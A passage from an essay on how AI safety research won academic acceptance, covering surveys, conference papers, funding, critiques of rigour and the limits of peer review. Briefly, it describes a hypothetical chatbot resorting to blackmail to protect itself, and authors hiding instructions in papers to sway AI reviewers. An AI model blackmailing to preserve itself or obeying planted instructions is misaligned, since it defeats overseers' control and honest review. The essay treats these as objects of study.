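Student demand has risen sharply. Transformer reported in 2025 that applications to the MATS fellowship programme had increased about 20-fold in three years, and that it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and said that academia was "not hurting for students".

MATS applications are an imperfect measure of academic standing, because MATS is not a university department and some applicants may mainly want a job at an AI company. Not all students are enthusiastic about the field, either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which about 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A year earlier, 70% of American voters had agreed with the same statement in a national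 poll.

Academic posts are harder to count. Stuart Russell founded a centre for alignment research at Berkeley in 2016, and Krueger, who co-organised the 2017 alignment workshop, has since been on the faculty at Cambridge and Montreal. These cases show that working on alignment didn't rule out an academic career, but not that it helped, since both researchers also had records in ordinary machine learning.

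### Which came first?

Acceptance at conferences might have earned the field respect, or the field might have gained respect first, making reviewers more willing to accept its papers. The dates rule out the simplest version of the first explanation.

| Date | Authors who want more priority for safety | Safety share of papers at the three largest conferences | Other signs and events |
|---|---|---|---|
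| 2016 | 49% | No count | First reliability workshops |
| 2019 | 68% (broader definition) | 0.3% | ICLR workshop on safe machine learning |
| 2020 | No survey | 0.7% | "AI Safety" is a NeurIPS subject area |
| Summer 2022 | 68% | 1.0% | AAAI announces its "Safe and Robust AI" track |
| October 2023 | 70% | 1.5% | ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement have all appeared |
| 2024 | No published result | 4.2% | AAAI announces its alignment track |

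Support for safety research rose while the main conferences were accepting only a few dozen safety papers a year. The large increase in papers came later, so it can't have caused the rise in support. NeurIPS and AAAI also named safety as a subject before there were many papers on it.

Chatbots and famous signatories can't have caused the early rise either, because the 2022 survey closed on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They are a much more plausible cause of the later jump in papers than of the change in what researchers said they wanted.

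A few early papers may still have mattered, since one widely read paper can change more minds than many obscure ones. The 49% figure dates from 2016, the year "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, and over the next six years researchers saw its robot examples, the workshops and the first experiments on learning from human preferences. But the paper that probably had the most influence never went through a conference, so even if early papers changed minds, much of the credit belongs to how the ideas were worded and to the authors' reputations. By 2022 researchers had also seen more AI systems go wrong in ordinary use, and if safety research is defined broadly, that alone could have made them want more of it.

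The field later benefited from the prestige of people known for other work. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement on AI risk. Among them were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and had earned their reputations through work on neural networks long before safety was a conference subject. When a colleague called alignment fringe, a young academic who wanted to study it could now point to them without citing any safety papers.

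Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that the field grew through a community that supported its own work, according to a seminar page from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research. They studied four parts of the community: its web forums and careers advice, its forecasts about AI, its research, and its prize competitions. Each supports the others. A student might find the forums, take careers advice from the same circle, enter a competition and then write papers that others in the community cite. As members moved into companies, universities and policy organisations, they took the ideas with them.

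In this account, papers are one of several ways the community persuades and recruits people, rather than the start or the result of the process. Ahmed and colleagues also point to the large sums that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed to effective altruist causes in 2022, before his company went bankrupt. Other donors continued to give. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI.

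The account by Ahmed and colleagues fits the early years well, when the community sponsored workshops, advertised large prizes and had links to a good share of the few safety papers. Even the AI Impacts surveys are part of the forecasting they describe. The account fits recent papers less well, because few of them have known links to the community. The subject now attracts people who have never needed the community's money or advice.

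It is also hard to say what would have happened without the community. Ahmed and colleagues describe how its influence spread, but they do not show that researchers would otherwise have ignored the subject. Chatbots that gave dangerous advice would have interested some researchers anyway.

Acceptance still seems to have helped some papers, such as Nanda's on grokking. Someone could test this more widely by using ICLR's public reviews to find safety papers that were narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected, then comparing how often researchers outside the field later cited each group. Papers close to the cutoff should be of similar quality, so a large gap in citations would suggest that acceptance itself helped.

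### Respect for the methods, doubt about the danger

Accepting safety papers did not necessarily mean agreeing about the danger. In the surveys, researchers' support for safety research grew, but their estimates of the risk of catastrophe did not. The median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

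A 5% chance of extinction is still very high for a technology that these people build. But if safety papers had been persuading readers of the field's gloomier views, the estimates should have risen rather than fallen.

Answers about alignment were similarly mixed. AI Impacts summarised Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable machine gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. In a separate question, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

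A reviewer can admire an experiment on reward hacking and still think the author's fears are silly. Reviewers who accepted the early Berkeley and OpenAI papers were vouching for the models and experiments, and those who accepted Turner's power-seeking theorem were vouching for the mathematics, whose relevance even Turner now doubts.

The word "safety" makes it easier to miss this distinction. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls it a "boundary object", a term that lets different groups work together without agreeing on what it means. A 2022 White House document used it to cover discrimination and poorly tested systems, while a Californian bill used it mainly for mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could be safe in either sense and unsafe in the other. The meaning is similarly loose when a conference lists safety next to privacy, or when 70% of researchers ask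 for more of it. This looseness has helped the field, because people who reject its predictions can still support its research.

### Complaints about rigour and insularity

The old suspicion of safety researchers was mostly about the people they associated with. Krueger wrote that some bold claims on LessWrong led established researchers to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but are very confident. Getting papers accepted was a sensible response because it showed that safety research could meet other people's standards.

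More recent complaints are about the research itself. Transformer reports that some natural language processing researchers are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability. They say the newcomers "don't meaningfully engage" with the established conferences and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

Peer review ought to catch this problem, since a language researcher is more likely than a forum reader to recognise an old method under a new name. It is less clear how common the problem is. Safety researchers make the same complaint about academics, who they say take up ideas discussed on the forums years ago and almost never cite them. Both complaints can be true if neither side reads the other's work. Conferences can help only with papers that people submit, and reviewers who don't know the forums will miss papers that repeat ideas from them.

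The 2025 paper that compared studies of scheming with research on ape language makes a more serious charge, that worried researchers may be over-interpreting what models do. According to Sigal Samuel, who covered the paper for Vox, it calls for more careful research because it takes the risk seriously.

The comparison has limits. Ape-language researchers worked with a few animals over many years, and often the person who had trained an animal also judged what its signs meant. Researchers can run the same test on a model thousands of times and change one sentence in the instructions to see how the results change. If they publish the prompts and outputs, a sceptic can do the same, provided the company still offers the model.

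Repeating a test shows that a behaviour is real, but not what causes it. Suppose a chatbot playing an office assistant resorts to blackmail in 80 runs out of 100. A sceptic may get the same 80 and say that the model was following the plot of a familiar kind of story, while the original researchers say it was protecting itself. Deciding between them would require a further experiment in which the two explanations predict different results, for example one with the same incentives but none of the dramatic clues. Outside reviewers are well placed to ask for such an experiment.

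### What does review certify now?

Anyone who relies on peer review to settle such arguments has to consider how well it works. Reviewing is difficult, unpaid and compulsory for many authors, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly leave it to ChatGPT. ICML condemned this practice on its publication ethics page. It also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a language model, a tactic that makes sense only if they expect a model to read the paper.

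Some conference organisers are openly testing whether AI can help with peer review. AAAI's 2026 conference site, including its *Journal Track* (2025) page, lists a pilot programme for AI-assisted review, and NeurIPS lists an "AI Reviewing Experiment". A good system might catch mistakes that a tired reviewer would miss. It might also make reviews more alike, which would be bad for unusual papers, such as the many that safety researchers used to write.

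Even careful reviewers normally check whether a paper's claims follow from its evidence. They don't repeat the experiments. That is a bigger limitation for safety than for most of machine learning, because a safety researcher often wants to show that something will not happen. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%:

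1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

A model that passes all 1,000 tests could still fail on 0.3% of similar requests, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if it received a million. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, but an attacker will look for requests that the researchers left out. A reviewer can therefore confirm the test results and properly recommend acceptance even though no one has shown that the model is safe.

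Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure how alignment researchers deal with this. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers for certain good practices. Four of the papers were about learning from human feedback, three about red-teaming or safety tests, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

| Practice | Papers out of 10 | Plausible range for alignment papers in general |
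|---|---|---|
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| Reports worst cases or attacks | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 | 2% to 40% |
| Cites an independent check of its main claim | 0 | 0% to 28% |

Of the ten papers, only the four on red-teaming and robustness, where attacks are the subject, reported worst cases. Navaie puts most weight on the lack of independent checks in all ten, and argues that such checks therefore can't be common in alignment research.

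The arithmetic is right, but the test was hard to pass. A paper announcing a new result can hardly cite someone else's replication of it, and it could cite an outside audit or red-team exercise only if the authors had arranged one before publication. Other researchers may have checked some of these results later, but the study would not show it. Navaie has better grounds for saying that alignment researchers rarely arrange outside checks in advance than for saying that nobody checks their work.

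Navaie also coded the papers alone, so it is unknown whether a second reader would have agreed. Navaie warns against treating the figures as claims about the whole field. The full study is to cover at least 30 papers with two coders. If it also found no independent checks, the top of the range would fall from 28% to about 11%. It would still need a matching sample of ordinary machine learning papers to show whether alignment researchers replicate each other's work less often than other machine learning researchers, who Navaie says don't do it often either.
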